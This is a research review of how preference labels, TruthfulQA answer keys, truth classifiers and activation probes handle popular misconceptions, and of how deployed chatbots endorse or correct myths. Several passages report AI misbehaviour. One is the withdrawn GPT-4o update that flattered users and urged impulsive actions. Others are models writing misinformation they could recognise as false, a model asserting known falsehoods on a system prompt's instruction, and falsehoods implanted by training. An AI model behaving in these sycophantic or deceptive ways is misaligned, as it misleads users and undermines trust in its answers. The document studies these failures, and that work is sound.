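This may explain a result that seems to contradict theirs. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which raters' judgements of an answer's correctness agreed almost perfectly with their own judgements of its overall quality. This agreement could mean that raters care a great deal about truth, but it could also mean that they call the answers they like correct. In that case, a separate correctness score from the same person is a poor check on that person's preference.

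The table shows that a low rate of reported errors is very little evidence of the real rate, even for mistakes that a quick search would expose. These findings are not direct evidence about misconceptions, because a worker can miss a wrong quantity in a recipe without believing anything false about recipes.

### Second opinions from other models

Only one worker judged each of Anthropic's comparisons, so auditors cannot check that judgment against another worker's. They have used AI models for a second judgment instead.

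Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, re-scored the dataset with eight highly ranked reward models. All eight scored the worker's preferred response higher on 37% of the pairs. Only one to three did so on 18.7%, and none did on 7.1%, so over a quarter of the labels had low or no support. For instance, one worker preferred the advice to ask the dog what it wants for Christmas over the suggestion of a dog bed and toys.

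Three people then judged 160 of these pairs afresh and explained their choices. Among the pairs where all three people and all eight models rejected the original label, the researchers attributed 64% to simple mislabelling. The researchers list five other sources of unreliability, including subjective questions, differing standards and pairs in which both answers were harmful. Misinformation appears only in a category for pairs in which both answers were misinformed or irrelevant, so it is unclear how often misinformation was the problem. The list does not include raters' own false beliefs.

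The researchers also built a cleaned dataset by flipping the labels that all eight models opposed and removing the low-support pairs from the harmlessness part. A model trained on it did at least as well as one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 test prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. It also predicted preferences with 83% accuracy, compared with 72% for the other model, but each model had its own test set, so some of the gain may only reflect the committee making the labels more uniform.

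Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, found a similar rate of conflict using a different method. They compared a public reward model before and after its developers trained it on Anthropic's data. Training raised its agreement with the workers from 57% to 74% of pairs, but it scored the rejected answer higher on the remaining 26%. GPT-4 agreed with the worker on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on just 34% of those it got wrong both times. Revel and colleagues conclude that the two models have similar standards of helpfulness and harmlessness, which sometimes differ from the workers'. On questions of fact, the models' standards could be better or worse than the workers'.

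### Why raters disagree

Datasets with several raters per pair allow a more direct check. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind two of them, MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. Setting aside pairs with only slight preferences, they found that raters favoured different answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement.

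Most disagreements between raters came from taste or vague prompts. Answer length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24% (a disagreement could have several causes). Disagreements therefore reveal some factual mistakes, those that one rater caught and another missed or forgave.

In the same study, training on majority votes made a reward model more confident. On MultiPref pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice, a Bradley–Terry model trained on every individual rating gave its favoured answer a 67% chance of winning on average, compared with 79% for a model trained on majority labels. This corresponds to an increase in the score gap between the two answers from about 0.7 to 1.3 points. The difference was much smaller on HelpSteer2 (72% and 75%).

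Some audits check whether the same person rates similar items consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale and found that the same rater scored near-identical items at least 15 points apart in 20% of pairs in the first dataset and 36% in the second. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Removing the least consistent raters from the second dataset changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

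### Agreement on a wrong answer

These methods all flag possible errors by looking for disagreement between raters, between a rater and a model, or between a rater's answers on different days, so they miss misconceptions that nearly everyone holds.

Suppose five raters choose between an answer that endorses learning styles and one that corrects it, and each follows their own belief. If 93% of the pool believes the claim, as in Macdonald and colleagues' survey, all five pick the myth 70% of the time. Five raters are unanimous only 6% of the time on a matter of taste that divides the pool evenly. A filter that keeps only unanimous pairs would therefore discard nearly all the harmless disputes about taste and keep most of the labels that favor the myth, so those labels would make up a larger share of the filtered data than of the original.

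If 60% of the rater pool believes a myth, five raters will be unanimous for or against it only 9% of the time, so an audit of disagreements would usually flag it. These audits become less effective as a misconception becomes more popular.

Checking raters for consistency has the same weakness. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot detect someone who misreads the criteria in the same way every time, and a person who has always believed in learning styles will pass a retest. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes an automated version of the problem, in which a language model assigns attributes to a prompt and these apply to every candidate answer. The labels are reproducible, but one wrong attribute can affect all the answers to that prompt.

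A reward model trained on the data under audit also fails to expose myths that the workers share. Careless labels stand out because they conflict with the model's scores, but the model learns a shared myth like any other predictable pattern in the workers' labels. A pair labeled according to that myth therefore ends up among the 74% on which the model and workers agree.

Outside reward models could do better if they make different mistakes. If eight models each favoured the myth on 35% of prompts, independently, all eight would do so on about 0.02% of them. If their errors overlapped completely, all eight would do so on 35%. Real committees fall somewhere between. Yeh and colleagues chose models that other teams had trained separately, but such models typically learn from large public preference datasets, such as UltraFeedback, and from much the same internet text. Where the models all favour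 a myth, cleaning makes the data worse, because if a worker had correctly chosen the correction, all eight models would disagree and the procedure would flip the label.

A committee of models is probably a better check on myths than another panel of raters from the same crowd, because modern models can correctly answer some questions that most raters get wrong. But an auditor can't tell from the models' agreement alone whether they are right or share the raters' misconception.

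### What an audit for misconceptions would need

An audit first needs enough pairs that set a popular myth against its correction. If one pair in 1,000 does this, Anthropic's dataset contains about 160 such pairs. Yeh and colleagues had people examine only 160 pairs in total, and if those were drawn at random, there would be an 85% chance that none was of this kind. Even the 15,000 pairs in the regression would include only about 15, too few to affect its weights. An auditor would have to start from a list of misconceptions and search the dataset for them, paying most attention to the pairs on which raters agreed.

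Some datasets may contain very few pairs that contrast an accurate answer with an inaccurate one, for example because both answers usually repeat the myth. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. They identify both without deciding in advance what to look for, using sparse autoencoders, which extract recurring features from a model's internal representation of text. The paper reports that, across seven datasets, a small number of readable features account for most of the signal. A belief about the colour of the sun is unlikely to be among them, so the method would not replace searching for particular myths, but it could show which datasets contrast accurate and inaccurate answers at all.

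The auditor also needs correct answers that don't come from the raters. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested human annotators on pairs of long factual answers, with one to three wrong names, numbers or dates planted in one answer of each pair. The three annotators called 18% of the comparisons ties and picked the more accurate answer in 77% of the rest, so about 19% of all their judgements were wrong. Measuring agreement between annotators can't provide this error rate. The planted errors weren't things people already believed, so an audit for misconceptions would instead use false claims that surveys show people believe. For well-known myths, AI judges might supply some of the correct answers, since the study's baseline judges did almost perfectly on pairs built from TruthfulQA. However, they may have seen that test in training, and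 published answer keys also contain errors.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a labelling process in which annotators could use search engines and leading chatbots, and prioritised objective pairs with little controversy. A language model checked each answer in those pairs for correctness before the annotator saw it. This step is unusually well suited to catching popular myths, because they look objective and uncontroversial and so are checked even when the annotator has no doubts. It can catch a myth only if the language model identifies it as false.

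Finally, the auditor would need every rater's vote and a measure of how many raters hold each belief. If raters reward falsehoods because they believe them, more widely held myths should get a larger share of the votes, even when the user has expressed no opinion.

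## Truthfulness benchmarks and the classifiers trained on them

An auditor can take correct answers from reference works instead of from the raters. TruthfulQA, which supplied some of the myths in the experiments above, has an answer key of this kind. Nobody voted on the key, so a crowd's misconceptions can't enter it directly. But the people who wrote it could still make mistakes, and researchers use it both to grade models and to train truthfulness classifiers.

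### Writing the questions and the key

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them in the text it learned from. The researchers wrote all 817 questions, in 38 categories that include health, law, finance and superstitions. They began with questions they thought some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used this experience to write another 380, which they didn't test on the model. The selection therefore reflects the researchers' sense of what people get wrong rather than survey data on how many people hold each belief.

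Each TruthfulQA question has several true and several false reference answers. For "Where is Walt Disney's body?", the true answers include his cremation, and the false ones include the theory that he is frozen. The researchers took the true answers from a source listed with each question, such as Wikipedia, and searched the web for misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories to supply the false ones. TruthfulQA counts only literal truth, so a claim that holds only within astrology counts as false. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so the researchers also scored whether answers were informative.

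Two outside researchers each checked a sample of TruthfulQA's questions. One saw 100 questions, each with a true and a false reference answer, and disagreed with the key on 7%. The other answered 250 questions with internet access, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false. They attributed some of the disagreement to haste, edited 43 questions to make them less ambiguous, and estimated that careful readers would dispute their grading on 2–6% of questions. The two samples left out at least 467 of the 817 questions.

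### A judge trained on the key

Marking full-sentence answers by hand is slow, so Lin and colleagues trained a truthfulness classifier, GPT-judge, to do it. They fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 model answers, each labelled true or false. The researchers labelled the model answers themselves, consulting sources when no reference answer was close enough.

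TruthfulQA tested its judge by training it without one family of language models and comparing its labels for that family's answers with human labels. The two matched on 80–96% of answers, depending on the model and prompt. They also matched on 89.5% of the human participant's answers, but 94% of those answers were true, so labeling every answer true would have been more accurate.

GPT-judge was especially error-prone on long or qualified answers. For example, it wrongly marked as false an answer explaining that Earth's gravity does pull on the International Space Station, but that the motion of the people inside leaves them weightless. Good corrections of popular myths often take this form.

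The judge's training set included all 817 questions, because Lin and colleagues only needed it to grade new answers to them. Its accuracy is therefore little evidence of whether it could recognise a misconception outside the list. Where the answer key is wrong, a judge that has learned it accurately will also be wrong.

### Scores then and now

In 2021 the best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that told it to avoid common myths, was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for the human participant. Many of its truthful answers were non-answers, and only 21% of all its answers were both true and informative. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 described a mirror, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better when the researchers changed a few words so that a question no longer touched a myth, for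 instance by replacing fortune cookies with chocolate chip cookies. This supports the idea that the models had learned the falsehoods from people.

Those results are now out of date. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) corrected the answer key and then found that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave false answers to 18% of questions. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models come close to the human score on a simpler version from 2025, which offers one true and one false answer. It also cites a public leaderboard whose best score in May 2026 was only 66.9%, but the top model was the small Granite 3.3 8B, so the leaderboard probably omits the strongest systems.

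### Errors in the key

While marking model answers, Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues found correct ones missing from the answer key. They checked every question against official and other sources and updated 238 entries (29%). Many of these entries were incomplete rather than false, so 29% is not the share that was false. For example, the original key listed Miami, New Orleans, Boston and a few other cities as getting more rain than Seattle, and the team added more. A grader that relied too closely on the original list could reject a correct answer, but it would not learn a myth from it.

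*HalluLens* (2025) describes entries with more serious faults. One question asks whether there is strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial for children's development. The answer in the key is no, but *HalluLens* cites research that disputes this. Informed people could reasonably disagree, depending on what "crucial" means, but a classifier trained on the key learns one side as fact. Another question asks in which Asian countries "weed" is legal. The answer in the key is that recreational use is illegal in all of them, though the question doesn't specify recreational use. Thailand decriminalised cannabis after the benchmark came out and later reversed course, so the answer was wrong for a while.

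The scoring method can also produce wrong marks. In the original multiple-choice test, known as MC1, a program calculates the probability the model assigns to each ready-made answer and takes the most probable as its choice. *HalluLens* reports that more than 200 of Llama 3.1 405B's answers, about a quarter of the test, were marked wrong under this method but could have been factually correct. The model may assign a false option the highest probability because of its wording. MC1 nevertheless became more common than GPT-judge, whose underlying OpenAI model is no longer available.

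Errors in a sourced answer key, unlike a crowd's errors, occur mainly on questions that are ambiguous, disputed or out of date. On well-documented myths, the key is probably still much more accurate than a crowd's vote.

### Telling true answers from false ones by their style

Even when the answer key is correct, a classifier can learn to recognize style instead of truth if true and false answers are written differently. In the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, many options were paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could look for the odd one out. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% this way without seeing the questions. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) explains that the paraphrases were included to help people grade free-form answers, and that models could exploit such patterns because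 they saw all the options at once. The new version offers one true and one false answer per question.

Namjoo and colleagues tested whether the replacement still gives the truth away. They took its 790 pairs and measured six features of each answer:

- how many negative words it contains
- whether it opens with one
- how much it hedges
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

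They then trained a logistic regression to label each answer true or false from these numbers alone, and tested it on pairs it had not seen. It was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Negative words were the most useful clue to whether an answer was true. According to the project's page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. "Nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones, because the true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens.

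To clean the dataset, Namjoo and colleagues scored each pair $i$ by how much it reinforced the pattern:

$$b_i = \sum_{f} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{i,f}|$$

Here $\Delta_{i,f}$ is the difference between the pair's true and false answers on feature $f$, in standard deviations, and $\beta_f$ is the regression's weight for that feature. The sum includes only features on which the pair's answers differ in the same direction as in the dataset as a whole. The procedure removes the pair with the highest score, refits the regression and repeats until the features carry almost no information. It then restores any pairs that can be added back without making the features informative again. This left 476 pairs, on which the style classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%.

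That drop is in the score of a classifier that sees only style, and language models' scores may not fall as far. The ranking of 14 open models on the cleaned pairs correlated at 0.915 with their ranking on all 790, a little below the average of 0.96 for random subsets of the same size. However, the cleaned set is less useful for studying misconceptions. Cleaning kept only 6 of 22 pairs on superstitions, 6 of 19 on psychology and 3 of 16 on nutrition, because "no" is so often the right answer in those categories.

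The team next tested whether the shortcut also affected classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They trained these on TruthfulQA's answers, then tested them on 131 new pairs that reversed the usual style: the true answer was a flat positive statement, and the false one was longer, hedged and negative. For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy was 26.7% after training on all 790 pairs and 45.0% after training on the cleaned pairs. Cleaning improved accuracy on the reversed pairs by a statistically significant amount for five of the nine models tested. It made no significant difference for any of the nine on 131 ordinary factual questions written without attention to style.

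A classifier that has learned to associate negative words with truth may therefore do well except on myths that contain such words. For example, it would tend to rate the popular misconception "There is no gravity on the International Space Station" as true.

Other training sets have worse leaks. In HaluEval, a collection of accurate and invented answers, the invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Namjoo and colleagues measured the leak by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 by chance. The six features reached an AUC of 0.715 on TruthfulQA and 0.973 on HaluEval.

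### Political lean in models trained on facts

Training on truth labels may also change how a model scores claims that have little to do with the labelled facts. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones and then tested them on politics. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA, FEVER (claims about people, places and things, drawn from Wikipedia), SciQ (school science) and 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. They trained three sizes of the language model Pythia on each dataset and repeated each of the 12 combinations five times with different splits of the data.

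For the test, GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

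The truth-trained models had only a small political lean. In a regression across all 12 combinations, the general coefficient for political leaning favoured the left by 0.05 points, which means winning about 51% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. After adjusting for topic, the left led by 0.23 points on labour unions, or about 56% of comparisons, and the right led by 0.15 points on the death penalty. Strong optimisation pressure could still make the larger of these leads matter.

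Openly partisan training items are unlikely to explain the political lean. Fulay and colleagues searched the datasets for political keywords, read the matches, and removed the political content before training, but the lean still appeared. The political content made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other three datasets. Subtler bias in the items remains possible, and in a spot check, 5–10% of the machine-written facts were not clearly objective.

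The mix of topics in the test affects the average lean but can't explain all of it, since each pair compares two statements on the same topic. The left lean would have been smaller if the test had included more pairs about taxes and the death penalty, where the models preferred the right-leaning side, and larger if it had included more about unions. "Left-leaning" is a fair description of the models' average preference over these statements, but it doesn't reliably predict which side they prefer on any single issue.

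To check for effects of style, the researchers trained a much simpler model that counts words and short phrases. On the machine-written facts, it leaned the same way as the reward models, so style may well explain the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relation to theirs, which is decent evidence that particular words, including the negative ones Namjoo and colleagues found, don't explain those results. A word counter would miss differences in tone or sentence structure, though, and Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5 may have written the two sides in systematically different styles.

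The remaining possibility is that the correlation is real, either because left-leaning statements on some topics fit the established facts better or because left-leaning and factual statements tend to appear together in the text that models learn from. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a left lean comes with alignment and cites the many studies that have found one, but the number of such studies doesn't identify the cause. The political statements in Fulay and colleagues' test are mostly opinions with no truth labels, so the test can't distinguish a model that has learned which side is more accurate from one that associates a factual tone with the left.

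Pythia could also have had the lean before it was trained on facts, which would fit the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). Fulay and colleagues don't establish where the lean came from, but training the same models with the true and false labels shuffled would help to separate this explanation from an effect of the labels.

A reward model's apparent political lean also depends on the test. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared seven public reward models with Americans' answers to Pew opinion surveys. Overall, the models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education, neither of which obviously suggests a left lean. Yet two of the seven, UltraRM and a DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant, were among the three public models that leaned left in Fulay and colleagues' test.

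### Reading truth from a model's internal activity

Instead of training a whole language model to judge statements, researchers can look for signs that it already represents them as true or false. As the model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) explains the usual method for building a truth probe from them. Researchers feed the model statements labelled true or false, record the activations at one layer, and fit a simple classifier to them, such as a logistic regression, without changing the model. The classifier's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further a statement's activations lie along it, the higher the probe scores the statement for truth.

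Probes built this way can be very accurate on plain facts. *Social Priors* (2026) describes one fitted to Qwen3-32B with statements about cities, Spanish–English translations, and negations of both. The negations help separate truth from grammar, because a direction learned only from positive statements also picks up whether a sentence contains "not". The researchers applied the same direction to 15 models and 200 new statements, and the AUC was between 0.94 and 1.00. But with the threshold set so that 1% of false statements passed as true, the probe recognised only half of the true ones in the median model.

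Accuracy on such statements doesn't show what the probe has learned. Most people who know anything about a city's location have it right, so the truth, common belief and the labeller's opinion all give the same answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines a similar problem in models instructed to answer falsely. A probe fitted only on examples where the true answer and the required answer coincide could be tracking either. If it then scores below chance on a model told to lie, it may be tracking the required answer, and the model may still represent the truth. The paper recommends fitting probes on examples where the two answers differ. The same reasoning applies to misconceptions, because a probe fitted only where truth and common belief agree may have learned to predict what people believe, which is the human-simulator problem in a smaller classifier.

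Some evidence suggests that models represent common belief separately from truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared falsehoods that people believed in a past era with falsehoods they did not believe. A probe that separated the two groups pointed in a direction nearly at right angles to the truth probe's. So a truth probe fitted to accurate labels need not detect popular belief. But if believers had labelled some of the training statements, a mixture of the two directions might fit those labels better than truth alone, and the probe could learn that mixture. The paper also warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, which is a particular worry with popular myths because they appear many times in training data.

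A probe's output also depends on what the model has been taught. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers implanted false facts in models, either by prompting or by further training on documents that presented the facts as true. Standard truth probes then scored the implanted claims as closer to known truths than to known falsehoods. A myth absorbed from pretraining text could score as true for the same reason, even if every label used to fit the probe was correct.

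A probe is therefore most promising for myths that the model represents internally as false but repeats anyway, for example because training rewarded it for agreeing with people. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) comes close to testing this. It evaluates eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny the facts, to see whether the probes recover the model's "default belief", the answer it gives consistently as an ordinary assistant. The researchers dropped every question on which the default answer was wrong. This suits their purpose, but it excludes any misconception that the model has learned as fact.

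## How deployed models handle popular misconceptions

When someone asks directly whether a popular myth is true, chatbots endorse it much less often than people do, which suggests that training did not copy raters' misconceptions wholesale. They do considerably worse when the question takes the myth for granted.

### Asking about a myth directly

In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models whether each of 50 popular myths about psychology was true or false. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model endorsed 8% of them, Llama 3.3 endorsed 22%, and GPT-4o endorsed 24%. In two sets of human answers to the same list, the rates were 63% and 51%.

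Every statement on the list counts as false, so a model that tended to answer "false" would have scored well. A few items are also debatable. The list includes the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatise and harm people, which a well-informed model could reasonably accept.

A second study, *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior* (Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025), used true statements as well as myths. It tested the free versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini on 20 myths about the brain and learning, most of them from Dekker and colleagues' survey of teachers. The chatbots wrongly accepted 26–27% of the myths, while surveys of teachers typically find 40–60%. They were wrong about only 6–17% of the true statements, so they weren't just rejecting everything.

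These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the predicted harm. But companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and even the best models tested endorsed a few of the myths.

### When the question assumes the myth

Teachers are probably more likely to mention their "visual learners" while asking a chatbot for help with a lesson than to ask it whether learning styles are real. Richter and colleagues rewrote each myth as a request of this kind and counted an answer as an error if it gave no hint that the assumption was wrong. The error rate rose to 51–66%, about the same as for people.

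Asking the chatbots to base their answers on scientific evidence helped only a little. Asking them to "explicitly correct unsupported assumptions" cut the error rate to 14–24%, slightly lower than when the researchers asked about the myths directly. So the chatbots could usually correct the myths, but didn't do so in response to an ordinary request.

Leaving a user's false assumption uncorrected is a milder fault than endorsing it. If a teacher asks for ways to teach visual learners, a list of diagrams and videos may be useful whether or not the class has any. But the teacher goes on believing the myth, and a rater who also believed it would see nothing missing from the answer.

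Koopman and Zuccon found that models generally endorsed the most myths when the user wrote "I truly believe" before the statement. When given a passage defending the myth before answering, Llama 3.3 endorsed 65% of the myths, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%, but Llama 4 only 4%. When the passage refuted the myth, no model endorsed more than 8%. Passages retrieved from a general collection of web pages usually reduced endorsement, although Gemini's rate rose from 8% to 10%. A chatbot that searches the web may therefore repeat a myth or correct it depending on which page it finds.

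Models do much worse on questions written to be hard. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) describes 585 patient questions, checked by cancer physicians, that each contain a false assumption. No leading model at the time corrected the assumption in more than 30% of cases. Language models had generated nearly all the questions to make other models fail, so the figure shows that such failures are easy to produce but is weak evidence of how often patients encounter them.

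Models also go along with falsehoods they can identify. *When Helpfulness Backfires* describes a test of models that could match brand-name drugs to their generic equivalents almost perfectly. Three OpenAI models still complied with all 50 requests to write misinformation that made no sense given those matches. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse, GPT-4o and GPT-4 refused more than 60% of the requests, a change that missing knowledge can't explain.

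Models also make the opposite mistake. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports that when users state a mistaken belief, models often correct the facts without acknowledging that the user holds that belief. This is unhelpful if the user only wanted the chatbot to take a note, but it shows that current models don't simply defer to users' beliefs.

### Repeating a falsehood fifty times

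In a 2026 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested whether models affirm false statements that are repeated over a long conversation. They wrote 100 false statements and presented each one to seven models up to 50 times in the same conversation. According to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026), the share of turns on which a model affirmed the falsehood ranged from 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (about four of 5,000 turns) to 12.3% for GPT-3.5 (about 615 of 5,000).

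GPT-3.5 affirmed more of the statements as they were repeated, a change the average does not show. It rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first, but affirmed 18 of them by the fiftieth repetition. In a separate test with increasingly argumentative prompts, DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods on 22.2% of turns, though its sarcasm made some replies hard to classify.

Kelley, writing for the university in *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, reports that all seven models were more easily swayed on obscure topics. This fits the theoretical prediction that a model with high confidence in a fact is less likely to drift from it.

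The rates can't be assumed to apply to popular myths. One of the statements was "A square has five sides", which hardly anyone believes and few people defend in the training text. Many people defend common myths there, so models might be worse at resisting them. But most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### System cards and fact-checkers' tests

Developers publish some newer results in system cards, the reports they release with a model. Anthropic reports that hallucination and sycophancy were "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. An outside summary of another Anthropic card, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, describes Claude Mythos Preview as the best Claude model tested by then on nearly every measure of honesty, which included resisting false premises.

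Progress has not been steady, though. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) that told it to assert something it knew to be false. Many popular myths, including the one about the sun's colour, would probably count as low-harm. Mythos 5.1 also declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. These measures combine many kinds of falsehood, so they can't show whether models have improved on the myths most people believe.

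Fact-checkers report higher failure rates, but they mostly test false news. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading AI tools on false claims circulating online. The share of responses containing false information rose from 18% to 35%, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The tests used neutral questions, questions that assumed the claim was true, and prompts meant to get around the tools' safeguards.

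NewsGuard tested voice assistants with three prompts for each of 20 false claims, and one of the three asked for a script presenting the claim as true. Gemini repeated the falsehood in 14 of 60 answers and ChatGPT in 13. These totals are hard to interpret because every failure could have come from the 20 script requests.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots gave misinformation about fake content and false claims online, in some cases after the charity had published articles debunking or discussing the same material. Training labels probably didn't cause these failures. A claim that began spreading last month didn't exist when raters compared the answers used to train the model, and most people may never have heard it. Poor search results or missing information are more plausible explanations.

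### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The clearest case of human approval making a widely used model worse is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company did not publish how much weight each signal received.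 In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. Users' approval was part of both the reward and the test, and a test based on approval is poorly suited to detecting a model that has learned to seek it. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes a comment by Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

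This is mainly evidence about the effect of training on users' approval, and it does not prove that raters' misconceptions end up in models. Users rate answers to their own prompts, so they can reward agreement about a quarrel with their sister as easily as agreement about the sun, whether or not anyone else shares the belief. OpenAI did not report whether the updated model endorsed popular myths more often. It probably did when users stated the myths themselves, because the update made agreement more likely in general, but there is no reason to expect the same effect on neutral questions.

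Users' approval can also be a poor guide to truth when no prior opinion is at stake. Researchers at Penn State and the University of Georgia had 477 people ask a chatbot a health question, which it answered incorrectly. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that participants found the answer more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. This held even for blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer. Where clicking was optional, those people may have been more sceptical to begin with.

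### Conversations that reduce false beliefs

Models can also correct people's misconceptions. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that conversations with a chatbot could durably reduce some conspiracy beliefs. Such a result would be hard to get if deployed models mostly entrenched falsehoods.

A model's effect on belief in misconceptions depends heavily on its instructions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructed several leading models to argue either for or against conspiracy theories, with permission to lie. Arguing for a theory substantially raised belief in it and arguing against it substantially lowered belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth on average. However, arguing against a theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction reversed the effect of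 arguing for one. Arguing against a theory also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while arguing for one had little effect on them.

Participants in the study rated the model that argued for conspiracies as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against them, and they trusted AI more afterwards. If a developer had trained on ratings from these conversations, the reward would have favoured the model that misled people.

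Trust in the model matters too. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried over three rounds to move people from an economic misconception to the consensus among academic economists. It persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased. A correct answer may therefore be least persuasive to people who see it as the opinion of their political opponents.

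In all these trials the researchers told the model which side to take, so the results show what models can do to reduce false beliefs, not what they do by default. An ordinary user who mentions a myth gives no such instruction, and without one, the chatbots in Richter and colleagues' tests usually left the myth uncorrected.

### Why a model's answers don't reveal their cause

Suppose two chatbots each state a myth in 20% of their answers after training on single votes with weak optimisation pressure ($\beta = 1$). If 60% of the first chatbot's raters hold the myth, training multiplied its odds of stating the myth by 1.5, so it must have stated it 14% of the time before training. If 40% of the second chatbot's raters hold the myth, training multiplied the odds by two-thirds, so it must have started at 27%. Users get the same mix of answers about the myth from both chatbots, although the raters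 made the first one worse and the second one better.

The same problem applies to good results. Koopman and Zuccon say it is difficult to determine why models accept fewer myths than people. The training text may contain more refutations of myths than endorsements, but most developers don't disclose what they train on. Koopman and Zuccon's experiment with passages shows that the models could write convincing text for or against a myth, so the pretraining text probably contained both sides. Human feedback could have made the models more likely or less likely to give the correct side, and the final answers look the same either way.

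Well-known myths have the most published debunkings, and developers know that outsiders will test models on them. A model that scores well on a famous list of myths may therefore do worse on equally popular misconceptions that nobody has listed.

Comparing a model before and after a stage of training gives better evidence about the cause. The GPT-4o episode allows a rough comparison of this kind, because the update altered a model already in use. But the update changed the handling of user feedback, memory and fresher data at the same time, so even OpenAI could only say what it believed had happened.

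### Do models make the same mistakes?

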